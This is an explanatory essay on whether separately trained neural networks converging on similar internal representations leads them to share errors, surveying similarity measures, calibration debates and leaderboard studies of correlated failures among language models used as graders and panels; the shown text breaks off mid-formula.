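# Whether convergent internal representations imply correlated model failures

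## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Networks that different groups train separately often encode their inputs in similar ways. Separately trained language models, the networks behind chatbots, also often give the same wrong answers. Showing that the similar encoding explains the shared errors requires evidence beyond what supports these two findings.

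If two models both miss a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, and each picks among those at random, they give the same answer a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 such questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Both missed about 22 percent of the test, or some 3,100 questions, and they gave different wrong answers on roughly four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Two Meta models that do appear to share a base agreed less often, at 97 percent, so undisclosed common ancestry is a plausible explanation for the Google and Writer pair. It is a weaker explanation for the milder agreement across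 nearly all pairs on the leaderboard. Those models may instead represent the question similarly, so that the same wrong option scores highest in each.

### Representations and outputs in a small classifier

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals into cat, dog and fox. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, applies a fairly simple function and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a photograph are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector, the photograph's *representation* at that layer. Suppose also that the second-to-last layer has only two neurons, so every photograph becomes a point on a plane. The first number grows with how pointed the ears are, and the second with the length of the snout. A typical cat is at (2, 0), a typical dog at (0, 2), and a typical fox, which has pointed ears and a long snout, at (2, 2). Ear shape and snout length are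 *features* of this network. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of activations.

The *readout* is the part of the model after the layer in question, and it turns the representation into an output. Here it is a single linear layer that computes one score per animal, and the model outputs the animal with the highest score. The cat score is ears minus snout, the dog score is snout minus ears, and the fox score is ears plus snout minus 2. The readout classifies all three typical animals correctly. A German shepherd has pointed ears and a long snout, so it is also at (2, 2), and the model classifies it as a fox.

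A second network, trained separately, may end up with its two neurons in the opposite order, so that cats sit at (0, 2) and dogs at (2, 0). The individual activations then differ between the networks, but the distance between any two photographs is the same in both. *Representational similarity* is a score of how alike two networks' activations are over the same set of inputs, and most such scores ignore the order of the neurons for this reason. *Functional similarity* compares the networks' outputs over the same inputs, regardless of their activations. It has to take the order of the outputs into account because otherwise, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a network that is certain of "cat" and one that is certain of "dog" would be treated as equivalent. Their survey describes about three dozen measures of representational similarity,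 which differ in what they ignore, so the choice of measure matters a good deal.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that representations are growing alike. It proposes that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of training data. The argument is that photographs and sentences both reflect events in the world, so a model that becomes good enough at handling either has to capture the regularities of those events. The name compares training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there can see of the world.

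Huh and colleagues argue in part that few representations serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves models fewer ways to differ. They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best of those representations, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The argument applies to models that have to do well on many tasks. They acknowledge that a system with one narrow purpose may succeed by using shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

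The hypothesis contains two claims that one can accept separately. The first is that good models end up alike, which Huh and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that they converge on an accurate statistical picture of reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is no consensus yet on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that different models may converge on a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. A language model's observations are mostly texts that people wrote, and people repeat one another's mistakes, so a model could capture the structure behind those texts very well and learn the mistakes too.

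### The inference in four steps

To get from converging representations to correlated failure, one has to accept all of the following:

1. Separately trained models come to have similar representations.
2. Models with similar representations produce similar outputs.
3. Similar outputs include the same errors, more often than the models' accuracies alone would produce.
4. This holds on the inputs where failure matters.

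Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. Convergence has the most research behind it, but it is still disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the 2024 claim on its own technical grounds.

Equivalent representations can force two networks to make errors without making them err on the same inputs. A readout gives one answer per point, so any network that encodes only ears and snouts, and therefore puts German shepherds and foxes at the same point, must get one of them wrong. Which one it gets wrong can depend on its training data. If the first network's readout labels the shared point "fox", it misclassifies the shepherds. A second network trained on many shepherds and hardly any foxes may label the point "dog" and misclassify the foxes instead, in which case the two networks never err on the same photograph at that point.

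Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational and functional scores cannot generally be expected to correlate. They do allow that if two models' outputs differ markedly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does with the shepherds and the foxes. But a high representational score does not guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may ignore a difference that the readout depends on. Something similar may happen in language models too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports high similarity in the layers before a model settles on an answer and low similarity in the layers after.

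Two models can also produce similar outputs without sharing errors. If two classifiers are each right on 95 percent of photographs and never err on the same photograph, they still agree on 90 percent of the photographs. Good models agree mostly on right answers, and that agreement doesn't show how they fail. *Error correlation* therefore means the degree to which two models fail on the same inputs beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Models that fail on the same input may still give different wrong answers, as when one calls a dog a fox and another calls it a cat. Whether the wrong answers match matters more for some uses than others. A majority vote suffers most when they match, because scattered wrong answers rarely win.

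Finally, measured agreement depends on the choice of inputs. The two animal networks would agree perfectly on a test set of only typical cats and typical dogs, although they disagree on every fox and every shepherd. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high functional similarity may merely reflect inputs that are easy to classify, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify the differences between models. An ordinary benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the rare or unfamiliar cases for which people want a second opinion.

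### Who has drawn the inference, or invited it

An early part of the argument concerns strategies rather than representations. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) asked whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. It reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should make errors on the same images, so if they share no more errors than expected by chance, that is evidence against a common strategy. It did not accept that shared errors prove a common strategy, because different procedures can behave identically. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list in different ways but always return the same result.

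Their findings also pose a puzzle for anyone who would replace their word "strategy" with "representation". The image classifiers they tested made strikingly similar errors, yet other researchers had found that copies of a single architecture, trained from different random starting points, often differ substantially in their internal representations. Geirhos and colleagues did not resolve the puzzle. If both findings are right, networks can share errors without sharing representations, at least by the measures then in use, and something else must explain the shared errors.

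Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, apply the argument to language models. They credit Geirhos and colleagues with the principle that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, and infer that mistakes can serve as a proxy for mechanisms. The sorting example shows the risk of inferring in that direction. They also cite the convergence that Huh and colleagues described and ask whether it leads to more similar mistakes. Using outputs alone, they find that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Convergence and the similarity of mistakes therefore both rise with capability, but overlapping training data could cause both without either causing the other.

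Kim and colleagues come closest to stating the link outright. In their review of related work, they mention that researchers have translated embeddings (the vectors that models assign to texts) from one model to another, and have found consistent activations at similar depths of different networks. Kim and colleagues remark in passing that these findings "suggest a mechanistic explanation for our results". They could not have tested this explanation, because their data consist of answers and ratings, not activations. None of these groups claims to have shown that similar representations cause shared errors.

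### The opposite reading

Huh and colleagues argue that if models approach an accurate model of reality as they grow, hallucination, the tendency of language models to output false statements, should become rarer with scale. This requires training data that is a sufficiently lossless and diverse record of the world, a condition they grant may not be met. They also predict that larger models should exaggerate the biases in their training data less, but still reflect them, and more accurately than before. This prediction lends some support to the view that convergence leads to correlated failures, since two models that accurately reflect the same biased data will be biased in the same ways.

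The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns how often each model errs and the other how much their errors overlap. Suppose two models each fail on 20 percent of questions, independently of each other, so both fail on 4 percent. Their successors each fail on only 5 percent, but on the same questions. Each model errs a quarter as often, yet joint failures rise from 4 to 5 percent, so someone who relies on the second model to catch the first one's errors misses slightly more of them than before.

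The optimist and the pessimist, then, disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Convergence on an accurate model should remove errors peculiar to any single network. But it won't correct mistakes in the networks' shared training data, and a better learner may only reproduce those mistakes more reliably.

### What depends on the answer

Much current practice assumes that different models fail on different inputs. Developers use one language model to grade another, or put several on a panel, partly so that no single model's blind spot decides the outcome. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same errors, one in ten does, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*,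 borrow a distinction from ecology. Having many components that do the same job protects a system only if those components respond differently to the same disturbance, and counting models, or the companies that make them, does not measure how differently the models respond.

Anyone assembling such a panel would also like to know beforehand which models are likely to fail together. Counting shared errors requires questions with known answers, which are scarcest for the difficult tasks where people most want help with checking. A representational score requires only inputs and access to the activations, so if it tracked joint failure, it could help people choose reviewers without an answer key. The activations of proprietary models are generally unavailable, so Tieman and Markou tried to predict joint failure from the text that models produce in response to unrelated open-ended prompts.

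Similarity between models' representations can predict shared failures without explaining them. Two models may have similar representations and fail together only because both learned from the same web pages. A similarity score would still be useful to someone choosing among existing models. But a developer who hopes to make a new model fail differently by changing how it represents its inputs needs the representations to be part of the cause.

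## What has been shown to converge

Researchers disagree about whether representations converge, largely because they measure convergence with different scores. Most of the dispute since 2024 has been about what each score leaves out.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same set of *n* inputs. The first model's activations at a chosen layer form a matrix *X*, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the second model's form a matrix *Y*. The rows have to match, but the number of columns can differ. If one model takes images and the other takes text, researchers use captioned photographs, so that row 17 of *X* belongs to a photograph and row 17 of *Y* to its caption. Researchers then usually centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from it, so that a constant offset doesn't affect the score.

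*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the overall geometry of the two sets of points and runs from 0 to 1. For centred matrices, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is another way to compute the same number that is easier to picture. For every pair of inputs, multiply their two rows of *X* entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large when the two rows point the same way. Doing this for *X* and again for *Y* gives two lists of *n*² numbers, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is high when the pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

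CKA stays the same when all the points are rotated or reflected, the neurons are reordered, or every activation is multiplied by the same factor. It changes when a single direction is stretched, even though a linear readout could compensate exactly. The directions with the most variation dominate the score, so a direction with little variation may barely affect it even if the readout depends on that direction.

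*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses less information. For each input *i*, one finds the *k* inputs closest to it in the first model, a set called *N<sub>X</sub>(i)*, and the *k* closest in the second, *N<sub>Y</sub>(i)*. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The score depends only on which *k* inputs are nearest to each input. Moving whole groups of inputs much further apart does not change the score if every input keeps the same *k* neighbours.

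Suppose three networks each have a layer with a single neuron, so that a photograph's representation is one number:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Siamese cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| German shepherd | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| Beagle | 9 | 8 | 72 |

With *k* = 2, the fox's nearest neighbours are the two cats in network A and the two dogs in network B. In both networks, each cat's neighbours are the other cat and the fox, and each dog's neighbours are the other dog and the fox. The overlap between A and B is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Network C puts the dogs much further away, but every photograph has the same neighbours as in A, so the overlap between A and C is 1.

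With a single neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.92 for A and B and 0.91 for A and C. So B is very slightly closer to A than C is by CKA, but C is identical to A by neighbour overlap. The 0.8 overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because two random pairs of neighbours drawn from the four other photographs would overlap by half on average. In general, the chance level is *k* / (*n* − 1).

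### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues based their claim mainly on neighbour overlap. In one experiment, they compared 78 image models with varying architectures, training objectives and training data, using photographs of scenes from Places-365. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could solve from a standard set of vision benchmarks. Models in the stronger groups had more similar representations than those in the weaker groups. Of their experiments, this one bears most directly on correlated failure because it compares models that do the same kind of job.

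Most of the later debate concerns a different experiment, which compared language models with image models. It used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, set *k* to 10, and reported the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the images, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP image models, which learn from images together with text, matched the language models best, but they matched less well after fine-tuning on image classification alone.

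Huh and colleagues claim that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, but their main evidence covers only how much models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024. This overlap reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, against a chance level of about 0.01. They left open whether this means strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain. When they used CKA, another measure of similarity, they found only a very weak trend, even between models that handle the same kind of data.

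### Width, depth and shuffled captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identified two reasons a raw score can rise with model size even when the models have not become more alike.

Wider layers can raise CKA even when two models have nothing in common. Suppose two layers with *d* neurons each produce independent random noise on *n* inputs. CKA should ideally be near 0, but if the noise is equally strong in all directions, it is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers of 128 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. This happens because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each model's list of *n*² products has large numbers where an input is paired with itself and small ones everywhere else, which makes the two lists similar. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions,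 which lowers the chance level but does not remove it. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width.

The other is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest result. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results will on average exceed the highest of 144. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, raw scores would rise with scale even if the models' representations had nothing in common.

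The study corrects for chance similarity by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that each caption goes with the wrong image, and recomputing the score. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. After several hundred shuffles, one can set a threshold *τ* that chance exceeds only about 5 percent of the time, and rescale the real score *s* to (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or to 0 if *s* is below *τ*. If *s* is the best score over all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the best over all pairs. This correction removes only the similarity that unrelated data would show, not the similarity two networks have because they received the same photographs, which is one reason even untrained networks can score high.

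The study applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that emphasises distances between close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations had converged on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern when the video models were large enough.

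On this basis the study proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis* that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models that agree on all distances also agree on all neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but networks A and C above show that the reverse does not hold.

### Whether the global trend disappears

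A correlation of 0.45 remains after calibration, and the drop from 0.86 may come partly from the calibration itself, as Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They object to taking the best pair of layers before calibrating.

The CKA score that two layers reach by chance depends less on their number of neurons than on their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation. Effective dimension differs from layer to layer. If one shuffles the inputs and uses the highest score over all pairs of layers as the threshold, that score tends to come from the pair with the largest effective dimensions. The real match between the two models may be in other layers, where chance scores are much lower, but it still has to exceed this threshold.

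Calibration can reverse a trend. For example, a small model with a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model might have a higher best score, 0.55, but a threshold of 0.40 because one of its layers has a very large effective dimension. Its calibrated score would be 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. The larger model scores higher before calibration and lower afterwards, even though neither model's representations have changed.

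Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models, where 1 means that similarity always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
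| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.0063. It vanished, shrank or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues decided in advance to compare either the middle layers or the last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in each of the four families.

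This does not establish global convergence, and Shi and colleagues conclude only that the question remains open. Their data are also limited to only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in six.

Another of their results weakens the case for both hypotheses. The procedure that Huh and colleagues used, and that later studies copied, caps unusually large activations before comparing representations. Removing the cap changed the trend with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So although the growth of neighbour overlap with size holds up well under calibration, it can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it is a reason not to treat the trend as settled for language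 models in general.

It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the original comparison with recent language models and found that alignment with image models had levelled off. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the captions were responsible. They compared 21 language models with a recent image model and correlated neighbour overlap with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. It was 0.66 on long, careful descriptions that people had written for the purpose, and 0.59 when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. This suggests that the quality of the captions matters more than their length.

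The correlation also depends on which capability is measured. In the same data, overlap correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on ARC Challenge, which consists of science questions, but not significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. Huh and colleagues had reported that language models whose representations were more similar to those of vision models also did better on GSM8K. On the newer evidence, a language model that improves at arithmetic does not necessarily represent captions more like an image model represents pictures.

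### Agreement on relations and on distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses the size of each similarity, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and uses only the identity of the neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that comparing the two scores therefore can't show whether convergence is local, or whether it concerns relations rather than distances.

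Another score, based on the minimum spanning tree, was designed to cover the whole set of inputs while ignoring distances. For each model, the tree joins all *n* inputs into one network with *n* − 1 links, chosen so that their total length is as small as possible. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, it rose with model size after calibration, as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

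Next they added distances back. Each shared neighbour or link now counted in full only if its length, relative to typical distances in each model, was the same in both. A parameter controlled how strict this requirement was. At a middling setting, where a 10 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39 percent of its original value and tree overlap kept 35 percent. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6 percent. Some loss is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. It is more informative that the scores also rose less steeply with model size as the requirement grew stricter, for both close neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on distances.

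That conclusion is weaker for global structure than for distances. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those shared by image and language models, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining shared links, which join separate clusters, are more numerous than expected by chance, but it isn't established that their number grows with size.

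The difference in distances, by contrast, seems to be real. If two models ranked all pairs of inputs from closest to furthest in the same order and one merely compressed the longer distances, the difference would be harmless. Shi and colleagues checked for this by fitting the most flexible order-preserving curve from one model's distances to the other's. Beyond what a straight line explained, the curve explained about a thousandth of the discrepancy or less. So image and language models differ in which pairs of inputs they place further apart, not just in scale.

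*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation of why models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. It assumes that a representation is approximately a sum of a few attributes from a large set, such as "has fur" or "is outdoors". An input has the same attributes whichever model processes it, but how strongly each attribute counts depends on the model's architecture and training. If so, two inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good model, though their exact distance varies between models.

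The study tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features. On a standard set of captioned photographs, neighbour overlap between models was usually higher for these features than for the original activations, especially between image and text models. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised the overlap for every pair of models. Both results fit the account, but it was partly designed to explain agreement that others had already observed. In addition, none of the models in the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

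Another experiment in the study compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500, from most to least frequent. The overlap between their representations declined steadily as the words became rarer, at about the rate expected if each model estimated a word's representation from a limited sample. The decline persisted among words of a single part of speech and among words that every model processes as a single token. If the same holds for whole questions, models' representations should be least similar on the topics that their training data cover least.

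### Neighbours among millions of inputs

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs may not be very similar to it. If a collection contains three pictures of cars, any two models that recognise cars will probably pick those three as neighbours for a fourth, whatever else the models encode. With a million pictures, two models may reasonably pick different neighbours. An image model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make.

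Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries and looked for their neighbours in increasingly large collections. With *k* = 10, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These values are still far above chance, but two models with the same representation would have matching neighbours in a collection of any size. Overlap stayed stable when *k* was always one hundredth of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues infer that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the inputs within each category differently.

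Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a change of scale, because a fixed *k* in a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances. This is largely a disagreement about emphasis, since on either account image and text models agree over long distances and much less over short ones. The weaker agreement over short distances matters for errors because a model rarely mistakes a dog for a bridge, and many of its mistakes are confusions between things that resemble each other.

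Nearly all of this dispute is about how similar image models are to language models, but someone using one language model to check another needs to know how similar two language models are. On the Wikipedia set, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap of 0.143 for the best pair of layers from an image model and a language model. Two image models reached 0.538, and a text-generating language model and a text-embedding model reached around 0.5 across many pairs of layers.

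Koepke and colleagues report that overlap between models of the same kind holds up in larger collections of inputs. Shi and colleagues found this only for very closely related models when they increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384 with *k* fixed at 10. Overlap stayed practically the same for four pairs of a small language model trained from different random starting points. It fell by more than half for pairs of different image models, and far more steeply for image models paired with language models, from 0.091 to 0.0085. So models that handle the same kind of data share much more than one would expect from the cross-modal debate. How much different language models share at a fine scale is less clear, because the language models tested all had the same design.

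### What shared neighbours leave open

The best-supported claim is that models converge on which inputs lie near each other in their representations. This is weaker than the claim that they share a decision rule. Every score in this section is based on comparisons between inputs, and none includes the readout.

Two readouts can label the same point differently, as with the shepherds and foxes earlier, even when their networks' neighbour overlap is perfect. Suppose networks A and C, whose overlap is 1, have learned only the labels "cat" and "dog". Network A's readout might label everything below 2 a cat and everything else a dog, while network C's uses a threshold of 50. Both classify all the cats and dogs correctly, but A labels the fox a dog and C labels it a cat.

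In real networks, the readout can also use much more than the part the models share. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement between image and language models, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. The agreement was never highest at the final layer, which is closest to the output.

Shared neighbours could still produce shared errors if both readouts give nearby inputs the same label and learned those labels from similar examples. Neither CKA nor neighbour overlap measures whether the readouts meet these conditions.

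## How often models fail together

A model's errors depend on its readout as well as its representations, so researchers measure shared failure by comparing several models' answers to the same questions with an answer key. Public leaderboards provide this data for hundreds of models. The measured amount of shared failure depends on which agreements researchers count and how much agreement they expect by chance.

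### Four measures

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions, both are wrong on 12, and exactly one is wrong on the other 16. They choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions they both get wrong.

*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, here 81 percent. It tends to rise with accuracy because good models agree mostly on right answers. Two models with 80 percent accuracy would agree on 65 percent of questions even if their errors were independent and they picked randomly among the wrong options when they erred.

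*Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues devised to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for accuracy. It uses only whether each answer is right. If the models' accuracies are *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, then

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),\qquad k=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

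where *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share one would expect from independent models. In the example, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.84 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.68, so *k* is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that fail on exactly the same questions score 1. But the score would still be 0.5 if the two models had chosen different wrong options all 12 times.

*Same-wrong-answer agreement* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here it is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent, whereas random choice among three wrong options would give 33 percent. The measure doesn't depend on how often the models fail together. Two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand score 100 percent if their answers to that question match.

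*CAPA*, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, combines the two kinds of information. Goel and colleagues kept the form of error consistency but replaced both of its terms. If *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) are the probabilities that the models give to option *o* of a question *x*, the observed agreement over a set *D* of questions is

$$c^{p}_{\mathrm{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

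This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c^{p}_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{n_x-1}$$

where the barred terms are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option, and *n<sub>x</sub>* is the number of options. CAPA is then

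$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^{p}_{\mathrm{obs}}-c^{p}_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

If both models are always certain of their answers, the observed agreement is simply raw agreement. The table gives all four measures for the example, and for a variant in which only 4 of the 12 shared failures match, as chance would produce:

| Measure | 9 of 12 match | 4 of 12 match |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.81 | 0.76 |
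| Error consistency | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same-wrong-answer agreement | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| CAPA | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Using probabilities prevents a tiny difference from counting as complete disagreement, as when one model gives two options 49 and 51 percent and another gives them 51 and 49. But it also means CAPA can rise because models grow more confident, even if each model's top choices stay the same. Two identical models have a CAPA of 0 if they always split their probability evenly between two options, and a CAPA of 1 if they are always certain (unless they are always right). Goel and colleagues report that their main trends are consistent across alternative measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain those trends entirely.

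### Correlation and joint failure

Someone who uses a second model as a check usually wants to know how often both models fail. If both have the same error rate *p*, and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the rate at which independent models would fail together. When error rates are equal, *ρ* equals error consistency, so the example above gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, matching the 12 shared failures in 100 questions.

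Joint failures can become rarer while the correlation between failures rises. If two models each fail on 30 percent of questions with a correlation of 0.2, both fail on 13.2 percent. If their successors each fail on 10 percent with a correlation of 0.6, both fail on 6.4 percent, about half as many. But the chance that the second model fails when the first does has risen from 44 to 64 percent, so the second model is less useful for checking the first. This chance is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each model's failure rate and *ρ* is the correlation.

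Joint failures can also rise while each model improves, as in the earlier example where they went from 4 to 5 percent. Evidence that errors are becoming more correlated therefore doesn't show by itself whether joint failures are becoming more or less common.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm, the source of the Google and Writer pair described earlier, the average over all pairs of 71 models was 60 percent, against a random baseline of 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The average there was 42 percent, against a baseline of 12.7 percent. Agreement exceeded the baseline for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm.

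They then used a regression to estimate how a pair's agreement varies with the models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, company made less difference, at 2.2 points, and accuracy made more. According to the fitted equation, two models from different companies agree on about 60 percent of their shared failures if both have average accuracy, 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 percent if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

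Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA scores against models from other developers in the same group, to reduce the influence of models derived from one another. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, and within the individual subjects of each. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that using a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make errors more diverse.

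The two studies overlap because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Their models are now old, roughly the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Both studies compared weaker models with stronger ones rather than following the errors of successive models over time.

Both groups also found that shared errors distort grading. A model that grades answers without a key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. It rated a smaller Qwen model correct on 71 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to score higher even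 after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

Correlated errors matter more as a panel of models grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that 100 human annotators chose most often. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

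A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have equal variance *σ*² and an average pairwise correlation *φ*, their mean has variance *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) / *k*. The mean of *n* independent judges has variance *σ*² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

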